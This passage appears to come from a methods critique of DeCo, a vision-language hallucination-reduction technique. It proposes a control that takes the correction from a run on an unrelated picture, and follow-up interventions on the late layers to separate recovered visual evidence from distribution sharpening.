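A better test of DeCo would swap the picture used for the correction. Researchers could run the model on the right picture but take the readout from layers 20 to 28 of a second run, with the same text and an unrelated picture. The correction would keep its usual size and its tendency to sharpen the distribution, but it would contain no evidence about the right picture beyond what the text reveals. If hallucinations fell just as much, recovered visual evidence could not be the reason. If the gain disappeared,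 the earlier layers must have supplied information about the image that the final scores underused. Even then, the late layers might have failed to build on that information without actively suppressing it. To tell which, researchers would have to intervene on the late layers, both in cases where the correct word had been ahead in earlier layers and in cases where it never was.
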